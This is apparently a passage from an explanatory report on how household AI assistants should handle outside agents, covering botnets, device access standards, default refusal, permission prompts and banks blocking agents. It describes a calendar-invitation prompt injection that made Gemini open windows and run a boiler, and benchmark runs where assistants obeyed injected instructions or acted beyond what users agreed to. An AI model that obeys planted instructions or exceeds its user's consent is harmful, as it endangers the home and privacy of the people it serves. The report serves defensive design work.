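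This arrangement will sometimes block requests that a sensible person would have granted, as did the permission lists that Xu and colleagues tested. Someone also has to write the rules, and a household has no security department to do it. But an overly strict rule has noticeable effects, such as a cold living room, and the user can loosen it, whereas there may be no sign that a stranger has persuaded a model to allow something it shouldn't.

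### NIST's plans for AI agents

NIST has begun to consider how its guidance applies to AI agents. A concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. Candidate standards include OAuth, OpenID Connect and MCP, and the project would also draw on the zero-trust guidance. It would produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

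A household assistant faces many of the questions that Booth and colleagues ask the public, including how zero trust should apply to agents, how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. But the project would begin with companies' own agents, which the companies can control and observe more closely. It excludes "external agents from untrusted sources" for now, and the supplier's agent is one of these. Booth and colleagues say that later rounds could cover public-facing agents and those of individuals.

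The comment period ended on 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses and still refers to the work as a planned project.

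## What compromised household devices show about admitting strangers to a network

There is little evidence yet of what happens when a household lets a stranger's agent onto its network, but households have for years connected computers that strangers programmed, such as cameras and TV boxes. These devices usually join with the same Wi-Fi password as the laptops. Researchers and law enforcement agencies have documented what happened when such devices were poorly secured or malicious from the start.

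### Mirai and the factory passwords

In August 2016 a malicious program called Mirai began taking over cameras, video recorders and home routers. It turned them into a botnet, a group of infected devices that carry out an operator's commands. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) describes how an infected device contacted internet addresses at random, looking for other devices that allowed remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten logins from a list of 62 factory usernames and passwords, some as simple as "123456". If a login worked, another program logged in and installed Mirai.

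This crude method infected 11,000 devices in ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in 20 hours. The botnet then stayed at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a new version began exploiting a flaw in routers, and shrank to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Antonakakis and colleagues got these figures by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for Mirai's distinctive probes and counting the devices sending them at the start of each hour. They saw probes from 55 million addresses in all, but internet providers often give a home a new address, so the same device could appear many times.

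Mirai's operators used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it becomes unreachable. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets in five months. One attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix and PayPal. In *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, Bursztein, a co-author of the study, calls those sites collateral damage in a war between gamers. The man who wrote another version of Mirai confessed in court that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitors.

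In all these cases the victims were other people, and the owners of the cameras had little reason to notice. Many owners did notice an attack in November 2016, when 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers stopped working, but a bug caused the outage. The man responsible said at his trial that he had only wanted to control the routers silently. A household that admits a harmful agent may likewise not be harmed in any way it can see, so a month without problems after the supplier's agent joins the network would be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

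Restarting an infected device removed Mirai. It didn't change the password, though, so the device could catch Mirai again.

### Kimwolf and the boxes that came infected

Mirai looked for devices that anyone on the internet could reach. A home router normally blocks connections that nobody inside asked for, so people tend to assume the devices behind it are safe. A botnet called Kimwolf got past that protection by starting from inside the home.

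It did this through residential proxies, services that route customers' internet traffic through ordinary homes. The FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that criminals use them to hide who and where they are. The software that turns a home into a proxy often comes hidden in a phone app or a cheap TV box. Proxy services were supposed to stop their customers from reaching other devices in the home, but Kimwolf's operators found a way around the block. Many TV boxes and digital photo frames accept commands from anything on the same network without a password, so the operators could infect them too.

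Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, gives the example of a guest staying for a few days who asks for the Wi-Fi password. The guest doesn't know that an app has turned their phone into a proxy. Kimwolf's operators rent access to the proxy, search the home network through it and infect a photo frame and a TV box. Both devices remain infected after the guest takes the phone home.

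The guest in this example is honest, and the supplier may be too. But if the supplier's agent has a connection into the home, anyone who breaks into the supplier's servers gets the same connection.

Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* puts Kimwolf at more than two million devices. Synthient sells proxy-detection tools, but its estimate is close to the 1.8 to 2 million reported by XLab, another security company. Synthient's founder says that after one attempt to shut down Kimwolf's control servers, the botnet went from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days. The proxy service it mainly used closed the security gap in late December 2025. In March 2026, the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* announced an operation against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had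 infected more than three million devices.

Some devices were infected before anyone plugged them in. Synthient bought several of the models it saw most often in Kimwolf, and they came with malicious proxy software already installed. The FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025) describes BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of millions of TV boxes, projectors, picture frames and other devices. Criminals had either installed the malicious software before the sale or hidden it in apps that the buyer had to download during set-up. The digital rights group EFF points out that owners may come under suspicion for crimes that other people commit through their connections.

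In November 2026 Google announced that it had helped dismantle a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that Google blamed the manufacturer, Videostrong, for putting malware on the boxes and selling access to criminals. A buyer who checked that the box came from Videostrong would have been falsely reassured.

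### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

Attackers can also operate devices in a home without getting onto its network. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed this with Gemini, Google's assistant. They sent calendar invitations with instructions for Gemini in the titles. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the titles. When the user then thanked it, Gemini opened the windows, started the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

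Google had tried to prevent attacks like this. Gemini used separate agents for the calendar and the home, and neither could start the other. Only a coordinating model could start them, but it also read what the calendar agent sent back, including the invitation's title. The instructions in that title therefore reached the model that could start the home agent.

Gemini was a confused deputy here, tricked into misusing its existing permission to operate the windows. Keeping the supplier's agent off the home network wouldn't prevent an attack like this, because the agent could still send the assistant a message or an invitation.

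*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which compares such attacks with conventional malware, notes that the instructions could take effect whenever the user asked about the calendar, though they didn't work every time. The instructions were stored in the calendar, so restarting the phone wouldn't remove them the way restarting a camera removed Mirai. But the attack had no control server, so the attacker had to choose the action in advance, whereas Mirai's operators could pick a new target every day.

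Assistants that run the same model may share a weakness, as cameras with the same password did. Wording that gets past one assistant will probably get past many of the others, and Nassi and colleagues note that inviting more people takes almost no extra work. The comparison is imperfect because a model may respond differently to the same text, whereas a correct password always works. The company behind a model can also change it for everyone at once, while many of the devices Mirai infected had no good way to receive updates.

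The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, months before they published. Google responded by requiring users to confirm sensitive actions, including controlling devices, and by improving its filters for suspicious links and injected instructions. It says it tested the changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. Google (2025) gives deleting a calendar event as an example of an action that may need confirmation. Confirmation is probably the most useful of these changes for a household, because it can work even when the model fails to recognize an attack, as long as the user reads the question.

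Google's statement called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its own product. Nassi and colleagues estimated that good defences would reduce the risk of an attack that opens the windows from critical to medium. They used their own scoring system and assumed a set of defences they had proposed, so the estimate isn't a test of what Google installed. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told Wired that the problem is "going to be with us for a while", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*.

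### Unique passwords and separate networks

The simplest defence against Mirai is to give every device its own random password at the factory. Mirai's list of logins worked because thousands of cameras shared each one. With unique passwords, a login stolen from one camera would not work on another, and an attacker would have to guess each password separately. Bursztein also recommends limiting how fast anyone can try passwords. UK law has banned shared factory passwords on most consumer connected devices since April 2024.

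Unique passwords wouldn't have protected the TV boxes that required no password or the ones that came with malware, but the principle of separate credentials still applies to the supplier's agent. If the agent gets the household's Wi-Fi password, the user can only shut it out by changing that password and updating every other device. Giving the agent its own credential lets the user cancel its access without changing anything on the laptops.

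Splitting the network into segments limits what a compromised device can reach. The router runs two or more networks over the same equipment and blocks traffic between them. Many home routers offer a simple version, the guest network. If the visitor in Krebs's example had used one, Kimwolf's operators could have reached the phone but not the photo frame on the main network.

However, segmentation does not restrict traffic to the internet. An infected TV box on the guest network can still take part in a DDoS attack or serve as a proxy. Devices on the same segment can also attack one another unless the router blocks traffic between them. Some household devices need to communicate with each other, such as a phone that plays videos on the television. If segmentation breaks this, the user may put everything back on one network.

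The supplier's agent runs on the supplier's servers, so it would need a way into the home network. The supplier could ask for a remote connection or send the user a small box to plug in. A box would be easier to contain, because the user could put it on its own network segment and allow it to reach only the thermostat and the supplier's server. An attacker who took over the box could still change the heating, but couldn't reach the laptops or the cameras.

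### Listing the connections a device needs

Somebody has to write those rules, and few users know which connections a thermostat needs. The manufacturer does know. RFC 8520, an IETF standard from 2019, lets it publish the list as a file called a manufacturer usage description. The standard works like this:

1. When the device joins the network, it announces a web address that the manufacturer built into it.
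2. Software on the network downloads the file from that address and checks the manufacturer's signature.
3. The software turns the list into rules for the router. For a thermostat, they might allow connections to the manufacturer's server and to the heating controls in the house.
4. The router blocks everything else.

A camera with a description like this could send video to its manufacturer but couldn't flood a game server. The router would also block strangers from logging in to the camera, unless the manufacturer had listed that connection as permitted. Antonakakis and colleagues had proposed in 2017 that devices report their model and software version to the home router, so that it could cut off remote access to those with known flaws until they were updated.

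RFC 8520 depends on the manufacturer being honest. Videostrong, for example, could have put its own control servers on the list. A compromised device might also announce the address of another product's file to get more permissive rules. Putting the address in a signed certificate can prevent this, but the standard also allows devices to announce an address without proof. Also, few home routers use these files.

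The supplier could publish a description for its box that lists two connections, one to the thermostat and one to the supplier's server. The router would then stop the agent from switching off the car charger. But the router only controls where traffic goes, so the agent could still use the permitted connection to set the thermostat to 12 degrees, or to work out from the thermostat's readings when the house was empty.

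### Matter's certificates and access lists

Matter, a smart-home standard that Apple, Google, Amazon and Samsung support, covers part of that gap. It has one check when a device joins the home and another for each later command.

The first is device attestation. The manufacturer gives each device a private key and a certificate. During set-up, the user's phone or smart-home hub sends the device a random number, and the device signs it with the key. The phone or hub checks the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority recognized by the organization that runs Matter. It also checks a signed statement that the product has passed certification. If a check fails, the phone or hub can refuse the device or warn the user.

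Attestation would keep out an unknown box that claimed to be a well-known thermostat, but not a certified product whose manufacturer later added malware in an update. It also doesn't cover the supplier's agent. Even if the supplier had its box certified, the agent that sends the box instructions would run on a server that Matter never checks.

The access list is more useful here. Each Matter device stores a list of who may control it and refuses commands from anyone else. An entry can cover the whole device or only certain functions, and it grants one of several levels of access. Each level in this table includes the ones above it.

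| Level | What it allows on a thermostat | Should the supplier's box have it? |
|---|---|---|
| View | Read the temperature | Yes |
| Operate | Change the target temperature | Yes |
| Manage | Change the lowest and highest permitted settings | No |
| Administer | Change the access list | No |

Some Matter thermostats can store a lowest and a highest setting. If the user sets these to 16 and 21 degrees, the thermostat itself rejects a command for 12. This works even if somebody has hijacked the assistant, provided the assistant too has only the Operate level. If it has Manage, an attacker can make it change the limits first.

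However, a Matter thermostat recognizes only the controllers in its own home. If the supplier's agent sends its request through the assistant, the thermostat applies the assistant's permissions, which is the confused deputy problem again. The thermostat can tell the supplier from the assistant only if the supplier's box has its own entry in the access list. Otherwise, the enforcement point in front of the assistant's tools has to tell them apart. An access list wouldn't have stopped the Gemini attack either, because the user had allowed Google Home to open the windows.

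### How agents differ from cameras

The botnet cases are a collection of failures, so they don't show how often admitting a device goes wrong. Billions of connected devices were in use by 2016, and Mirai never controlled more than a tiny fraction of them. Kimwolf typically infected cheap boxes from unfamiliar brands, often sold as a way to watch pirated television, whereas a licensed electricity supplier has a reputation to lose. The cases are better evidence of what an intruder can do once inside, and much of that applies to agents.

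Access tends to last longer than the reason for it. The guest in Krebs's example needed the Wi-Fi for a few days, but the infections remained after the visit. The supplier's agent might need only a week to learn how the house heats up, but it could still be connected two years later unless its permission expires.

A hijacked agent could reach more devices on a home network than Kimwolf did. Kimwolf searched for a few known weaknesses and ignored devices that didn't have them. An agent running on a capable model could look up the manual for each device it found and work out a separate way to attack it. No botnet described here did this, but current models can do that kind of work.

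An intrusion by an agent might also be harder to notice. Krebs writes that most people, and perhaps many security experts, couldn't set up their home network to record and interpret all its traffic. Someone who could might notice a camera contacting thousands of strangers' addresses. But if an agent whose job is to send heating data to the supplier also sent a record of when people were home, the traffic would look much the same as usual.

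The comparison between agents and devices is weakest on predictability. A camera does roughly the same thing every day until someone changes its software, so its manufacturer can list its connections. An agent can change its behaviour because of a message it has just read. RFC 8520 is meant for devices with one or a few purposes, and an agent is closer to a general-purpose computer. A list of everything an agent might usefully contact, such as weather services, price feeds and other agents, would be out of date within days, and a list long enough to avoid this would not restrict much.

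An agent blocked by the router can also argue for access, which a camera can't do. It might tell the assistant that it needs to reach the boiler because the thermostat's readings look wrong, and this might even be true. So, as with the policy engine's rules, the assistant's model should have no access to the router's settings, even if that means the user has to change them by hand.

The household only has to decide what the agent may reach in the home, not predict everything it will do, which makes the lack of a fixed list for the agent less important. The supplier's agent can consult any number of weather services from the supplier's own servers, and the household's list still has one entry, the thermostat. To reach the thermostat, the agent needs either an account with its manufacturer or a box on a separate network segment, and neither requires the password to the main network.

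## Refusing by default

An assistant can deny any request from another agent that its user hasn't specifically permitted. Similarly, a router that uses a manufacturer's list of allowed connections blocks all others. The alternative is to list what is forbidden and allow the rest.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for refusing access by default in 1975 under the name "fail-safe defaults", an idea they credited to a suggestion from 1965. They pointed out that the designers of a large system will overlook some of what it contains. Suppose a user buys a smart lock and nobody updates the assistant's rules. The assistant will give any agent that asks access to the lock if its rules list what is forbidden, but will refuse every agent if they list what is allowed.

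A mistake in a list of permissions also usually shuts out someone who should have got in, and that person soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed because it usually lets in someone who should have stayed out.

In a household, a wrongful refusal may never draw a complaint. Someone locked out of a file in 1975 could complain to the administrator, but a supplier's agent is a program at another company, and it may not tell the user that the assistant turned it away. So an assistant that refuses by default should report its refusals, perhaps in a weekly list of the agents it turned away and what they requested. Wrongly granted access can go unnoticed for just as long, since a calendar looks the same after a stranger has read it, and it can do far more harm in the meantime.

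Microsoft recommends the same starting point for agents inside companies. *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026) quotes Microsoft vice president Nadim Abdo, who wrote that an agent should "begin with no authority and receive only what it needs". Microsoft sells software for enforcing this, but the advice is much older than the software.

### A short table of rules

An assistant that refused everything would be useless, so the user has to be able to make exceptions. How easily an agent should get one depends on how much harm the access could do if misused and whether the user could undo that harm. This table lists what the assistant needs before granting access, assuming the agent has already proved who it is.

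| | The user can undo it | The user can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensitive | A standing rule from the user | The user's approval each time |
| Sensitive | The user's approval, with an end date | Sharing that the user set up personally |

Software should look up the right cell in a list that the developer and the user wrote beforehand. Anything missing from the list counts as sensitive and impossible to undo, which covers the smart lock. A more exact method would compare the expected downsides of granting, asking and refusing for each request, but somebody has to estimate them.

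The supplier's message contains several requests, and they get different answers.

| Request | Sensitive? | Can the user undo it? | Answer at first contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the thermostat between 16 and 21 degrees | No | Yes | No, until the user makes a standing rule |
| Set the thermostat to any temperature | No | Not if the pipes freeze | Ask the user each time |
| Read a week of the calendar | Yes | No | Refuse |
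| Get a list of the hours when the house is empty | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Join the home network | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Connect a box on its own network segment | Yes | Mostly, by unplugging it | Ask the user, and set an end date |

Refusing the whole message would cost the user the cheap heating, while the thermostat range alone probably delivers most of the saving.

A request for the list of empty hours gets the same answer as a request for the full calendar, because the list would help a burglar. The user can still share the list by approving it on the authorization server's own screen while signing up for the tariff. The rule only stops an unexpected message from triggering the disclosure.

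### How OpenClaw deals with strangers

OpenClaw implements default refusal through pairing, which its *Access control and allowlists* describes as the standard setting for direct messages. A sender the owner hasn't approved receives a code, and OpenClaw otherwise ignores the message. The owner can list pending requests and approve one by entering its code. If the supplier's agent wrote to the assistant on Telegram, the model wouldn't receive the message about cheap electricity until the user had approved the sender.

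Holding the message back protects against prompt injection, because instructions can't influence a model that never receives them. The code helps the user approve the right account, because two accounts can use the supplier's name but they get different codes. The user could ring the number on the electricity bill and ask which code the supplier's agent received.

Codes expire after an hour, so the user can't approve an old request after forgetting what it was about. OpenClaw also allows only three pending requests per channel. Without that limit, a spammer with a thousand accounts could flood the user with requests and wait for one careless approval. But the limit also lets a spammer fill all three places, keep the supplier's agent out until the codes expire, and then do it again.

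A sender who keeps writing doesn't get another code while the first request is open. This prevents two automated systems from replying to each other endlessly.

Pairing controls who can talk to the assistant, but it doesn't limit what they can ask for. Once the user has approved the supplier's agent, all its messages reach the model, including any it sends after somebody has hijacked it. By default, OpenClaw also puts everyone's direct messages in one session, so the agent would join the conversation in which the user had discussed the clinic. The documentation advises owners to separate the sessions if more than one person can message the assistant.

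Text from strangers can also reach the model in other ways. OpenClaw normally shows the model any text that an approved sender quotes, whoever wrote it, though the owner can change this. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenClaw's standard email feature summarizes new mail for its user and never replies. To write a summary, the model has to read mail from unapproved senders.

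On 4 March, GitLab's *OpenClaw has cross-account DM pairing authorization bypass via unscoped pairing store access* (2026) disclosed a flaw in pairing itself. Some people run OpenClaw with several accounts, perhaps one for tradespeople and one for family. Before version 2026.2.26, approving a sender on one account could also let that sender write to another account. The advisory rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10, and an attacker first needed approval on one account. But a user who had approved the supplier's agent on the tradespeople's account could also have let it write to the family account.

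OpenClaw checked that an approval existed but not which account it was for. This mistake let people in, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder expected a mistake in a permission list to shut people out. OpenClaw now keeps the approvals for each additional account in a separate file.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

If an honest agent is refused without explanation, it may keep trying, or its company may ask the user for a password instead. A refusal should explain how to get permission. But a burglar's agent will read the same refusal, so it shouldn't contain anything about the household. OpenClaw's reply to a stranger comes close, since it gives the sender a code and nothing about the owner.

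For the supplier's agent, the assistant could use something like this:

> This assistant shares data and device control only with agents its user has approved. To apply, contact the user through your existing customer channel. State the exact data or action you need, the purpose and an end date.

A refusal should have the same wording whatever the agent asked for and whether or not the user has it. GitHub, the code-hosting site, answers "not found" when an outsider asks for a private project, just as it does when a project doesn't exist.

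Small differences between refusals can reveal information about users and their homes. If one assistant replies "no camera found" and another replies "not allowed", the agent can infer which house has a camera. Also, if some refusals come instantly and others take ten minutes, the slow ones suggest that the user was awake and looked at the phone. The assistant can avoid revealing this by refusing immediately and consulting the user separately.

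The assistant can refuse without lying. "There is no thermostat here" would be false, and the supplier would know that if it installed the thermostat. If the enforcement point gives the assistant's own model a fuller reason, that reason should stay inside the household. Taraz and colleagues found that models tend to explain themselves to other agents, so ordinary software should send the refusal from a fixed text.

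Sending no reply is safer against fraudsters, since any reply confirms that the address belongs to a working assistant. OpenClaw offers this as a stricter setting that blocks unknown senders without giving them a code. The setting makes sense for someone who never expects to hear from outside agents, but an honest agent can't tell whether it was refused or there was a technical fault.

### Measuring the cost of refusing

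A test that counts only leaks would give full marks to an assistant that somebody had switched off. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, avoid this by pairing each forbidden use of data with a permitted one that the task requires. They set D to 1 if the forbidden use goes ahead and A to 1 if the permitted use does, and otherwise to 0. The score for the pair is

C = (1 − D) × A

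Suppose the user has agreed to share the empty hours, but not the appointments, with the supplier's agent. An assistant that refuses both requests (D = 0, A = 0) scores 0, and so does one that grants both (D = 1, A = 1). An assistant scores 1 only if it shares the hours and keeps the appointments private.

Refusing whole categories of data did very badly on this measure. A check that looked only at the type of data, as a rule like "Never give calendar data to outsiders" does, withheld most of the forbidden items but got no pairs right, because it failed to deliver the permitted items of the same type. Zhang and colleagues then had the system identify each item and look up that item's own permission, with ordinary software enforcing the result. The score rose to about 99%, and no forbidden item was disclosed word for word in 2,304 trials. But the researchers gave every item in these tasks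 a clear permission, and most households' calendars don't have that.

In another experiment, the researchers split a protected record into pieces that each looked harmless. Checking the pieces one at a time let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions (86%), while checking them together let none through. Both methods delivered the same 459 of 480 permitted items. An assistant could fail the same way if one agent asked whether anybody would be in on Tuesday evening and another asked about Wednesday. To avoid this, it would need to keep track of what it had already told outsiders, even when the questions came from different companies.

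Zhang and colleagues chose to let a request through, rather than refuse it, when their check couldn't identify the record involved. In the test that divided a record among the most agents, this happened in 19 of 168 cases. Refusing by default would have stopped the forbidden use in those 19 cases, but presumably also the permitted use of the same records, or about 11% of legitimate requests. The researchers acknowledge the trade-off but don't report a trial of the stricter rule. Losing 11% of legitimate requests seems acceptable to protect a list of the hours when a home is empty, but not to protect a thermostat that the user can turn back up.

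A precise refusal can even help with the task. In 24 scenarios adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the attacker's action in 21 when nothing stopped it. With a software check in front of its tools, it never did, and the number of tasks completed properly rose from 9 to 21. In one scenario, Claude added the right lunch to a calendar both with and without the check, but without it Claude also forwarded a private email, which the benchmark counted as a failure. Claude made exactly the prescribed tool call in 5 of 24 scenarios with or without the check, so the check didn't make it better at the work itself.

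Olieslagers and colleagues tested whole assistants on errands in a simulated world, with a simulated user who could answer questions. They work for Wajo, whose assistant Fo was one of those tested. In a typical trap task, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft, which sounds like permission to send it but isn't. A matched control changes one detail so that the assistant should send the message, and an assistant that holds it back fails. They ran each of the 60 trap tasks and 147 controls three times.

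| Assistant | Traps: did something the user hadn't agreed to | Controls failed | User's replies per control run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 41.1% | 4.7% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 6.3% | 0.06 |
| OpenClaw | 26.4% | 8.4% | Not recorded |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.7% | 5.6% | 0.16 |
| Fo without its guardrails | 11.6% | 6.8% | 0.40 |
| Fo | 5.8% | 8.8% | 0.42 |

GLM, GPT and Claude had only a one-sentence instruction to act for the user. Fo's guardrails, which hold or edit outgoing messages, halved the violations and raised the failures on controls by about two points. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. OpenClaw failed nearly as many controls as Fo, but its violation rate was more than four times as high, so holding back more often doesn't in itself make an assistant safer.

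Fo's caution caused other problems too. In most of the messages that its privacy guardrail changed, it removed a detail the user had asked to share, such as travel dates or the address of a property, and some recipients didn't get what they needed. These wrongful refusals didn't affect even the grades, which is more reason not to rely on complaints to reveal them.

Besides Wajo's interest in the result, the test has a limitation that matters for a gatekeeper: only two of the 60 trap tasks involved planted instructions. It therefore measures mainly whether assistants exceed their own users' wishes, and much less whether they resist a hostile agent. Olieslagers and colleagues cite an earlier AgentDojo result in which a filter for injected instructions cut successful attacks from 58% to 8%, but also cut the share of tasks solved when there was no attack from 69% to 41%. That is a much larger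 loss than the check by Zhang and colleagues caused, probably because the filter had to predict from the text what was harmful, while their check could look up what was allowed.

### Why US banks turned agents away

In October 2026, several large US banks refused access to customer accounts to outside agents, including many that were the customers' own assistants. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts on 13 October that the bank wouldn't let in "just any outside agent" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Citigroup doesn't let other companies' agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions in them, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America is limiting outside agents' access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes, and it wants a person to approve money leaving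 an account. The broker Charles Schwab was blocking Meta's Muse dozens of times a week, according to *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026).

None of these four shut agents out completely. JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share account data through open-banking providers, which connect accounts to other apps with the customer's permission. Muse gets balances and transactions through one such provider, Plaid. Schwab plans to let outside models look up balances and investment research over MCP, but not transfer money.

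The safety case for refusing agents by default is mostly about passwords. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, so the bank can't give it less access. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes no one by name but reports that one bank executive struggled to distinguish agents from one another, or authorized agents from rogue ones, and that some banks had seen agents appear to act independently of their users' instructions. On the same day, EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify the reported detections, and Morgan Stanley told Mills it hadn't observed any rogue agents on its platforms. These reports are therefore weak evidence, but the objection to shared passwords doesn't depend on them.

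The banks also have a lot of money at stake. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while some other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. An agent could move idle cash to a higher-paying account every night. Albu cites a calculation by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

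The head of Wells Fargo called such fears completely exaggerated, because customers can already switch to a better rate online in a few minutes, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). Customers can switch that easily, but most don't, and an agent would remove the effort that stops them. Banking Dive reports that JPMorgan is testing Smart Cash, its own AI tool for moving customers' money between checking and higher-earning accounts. Smart Cash could be safer than an outside agent because the bank controls it. It also lets JPMorgan offer the convenience without sending customers to a competitor.

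One argument for letting customers choose their own agent is that the money is theirs. They may already share their account data with budgeting programs such as Quicken, and a bank that picks the agent can pick one that never recommends switching banks. Dimon has said that customers who authorize an outside agent must take responsibility for that decision. If customers are to bear the losses, they have a stronger claim to decide which risks to take. California is examining whether large banks unfairly shift those losses onto customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). No federal law fully settles who pays, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* cites lawyers who think the disputes could end up in court.

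PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) describes a plan by the US consumer finance regulator to lift its ban on banks charging other companies for access to customers' data. Even if customers have the right to share their data, a high enough fee would keep out an independent agent as effectively as a block. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expect either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees.

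A workable position between the two sides is to give outside agents limited access. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The assistants can set up savings plans and place trades, but the customer has to approve each trade, and they can't make payments or withdraw money. US banks have good reason to refuse agents that use a customer's password. Their case for barring every outside agent from transfers is weaker, and will weaken further if agents can identify themselves reliably, which Personal Agent Protocol is meant to make possible. If JPMorgan still refuses an outside agent that accepts the same limits as Smart Cash, safety will no longer be a convincing explanation.

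A household shouldn't copy the banks' distinction between reading and acting. Read-only access protects a bank from having to refund stolen money, but the customer still loses privacy over every transaction the agent sees. In the heating example, reading the calendar is the riskier request.

The company behind a household assistant may also have a commercial interest in refusing access. If it sells its own energy-saving service, default refusal gives it a respectable excuse to turn away the energy supplier's agent. A weekly list of refusals would help the user notice this, but the user would also need to be able to overrule them.

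## When and how to ask the user

Passing a decision from the assistant to the user is called escalation, and it is worth doing only for some requests. Users can overrule a refusal only if they know about the request, and asking them about every request is the simplest way to ensure that they do. But this would also wake them over minor matters such as thermostat settings, and they would soon learn to tap "yes" without reading.

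### What a question is worth

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes a way to decide when a program should ask the user before acting. Horvitz's program LookOut read a user's email and could schedule a meeting by itself, offer to schedule one, or do nothing. It compared the expected value of each option, given how likely it was that the user wanted a meeting. Scheduling the meeting was best when that likelihood was fairly high, doing nothing was best when it was fairly low, and offering was best when it was in between.

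The same comparison works for access requests, with the user's own mistakes added. It needs six numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the request is harmful
- *B*, the benefit of granting a good request
- *L*, the loss from granting a harmful one
- *c*, the cost of interrupting the user
- *f*, the share of good requests the user wrongly refuses
- *e*, the share of harmful requests the user wrongly approves

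The three choices then score as follows:

Refuse = 0

Grant = (1 − p)B − pL

Ask = (1 − p)(1 − f)B − peL − c

Asking the user about a request always takes some of their time and attention. The request then brings a benefit if it is good or a loss if it is harmful, but only if the user approves it.

Suppose the supplier's agent asks to set the thermostat to any temperature it likes. In this example, with invented values, the request has a 1% chance of being harmful, a good request saves $5 on heating, a harmful one causes a burst pipe that costs $1,000, interrupting the user costs $0.50, and the user wrongly refuses 5% of good requests. Granting scores 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05 and refusing scores 0, so the assistant shouldn't grant the request on its own. The score for asking depends on *e*, the share of harmful requests the user would approve. If *e* is 0.2, asking scores 2.20 and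 is the best choice. If *e* is 0.9, asking scores −4.80, which is barely better than granting without asking. Asking stops beating refusal when *e* reaches about 0.42.

The result also depends on how suspicious the request is. With *e* at 0.2, asking is best when the chance of harm is between about 0.1% and 2.1%. Below that range granting is best, and above it refusing is best. With *e* at 0.9, asking is never best. A user who approves nearly everything adds almost no protection, so when a request is risky enough for asking to be better than granting, refusing is better than both.

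Changing only the loss gives different answers for different parts of the supplier's request (again with *e* at 0.2).

| Request | Loss if harmful | Grant | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, 16 to 21 degrees | $10 | 4.85 | 4.18 | Grant |
| Thermostat, any temperature | $1,000 | −5.05 | 2.20 | Ask |
| List of the hours when the house is empty | $10,000 | −95.05 | −15.80 | Refuse |

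The assistant still needs the user's permission for the "Grant" in the first row, but the user is better off giving it once, as a standing rule for the 16-to-21 range, than answering a question every evening.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and the chance of harm is the hardest to estimate. As with trust scores, the assistant's model shouldn't estimate it from the conversation. A developer can instead set a rough value for each type of request and let only verified facts change it, such as a domain that matches the one where the user pays the electricity bill.

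### How often people approve what they shouldn't

The figures that companies publish about permission prompts don't measure *e*. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. That rate could reflect approval fatigue, the tendency of people who see many prompts to approve them without reading, but careful users would also approve most prompts because most of what a coding agent asks to do is fine. With the values above, a user who catches four out of five harmful requests approves 94.25% of all prompts, compared with 94.95% for a user who catches one in ten. To tell these two users apart, a developer would have to mix fake harmful requests in with real requests and count how many of the fake ones each user approved.

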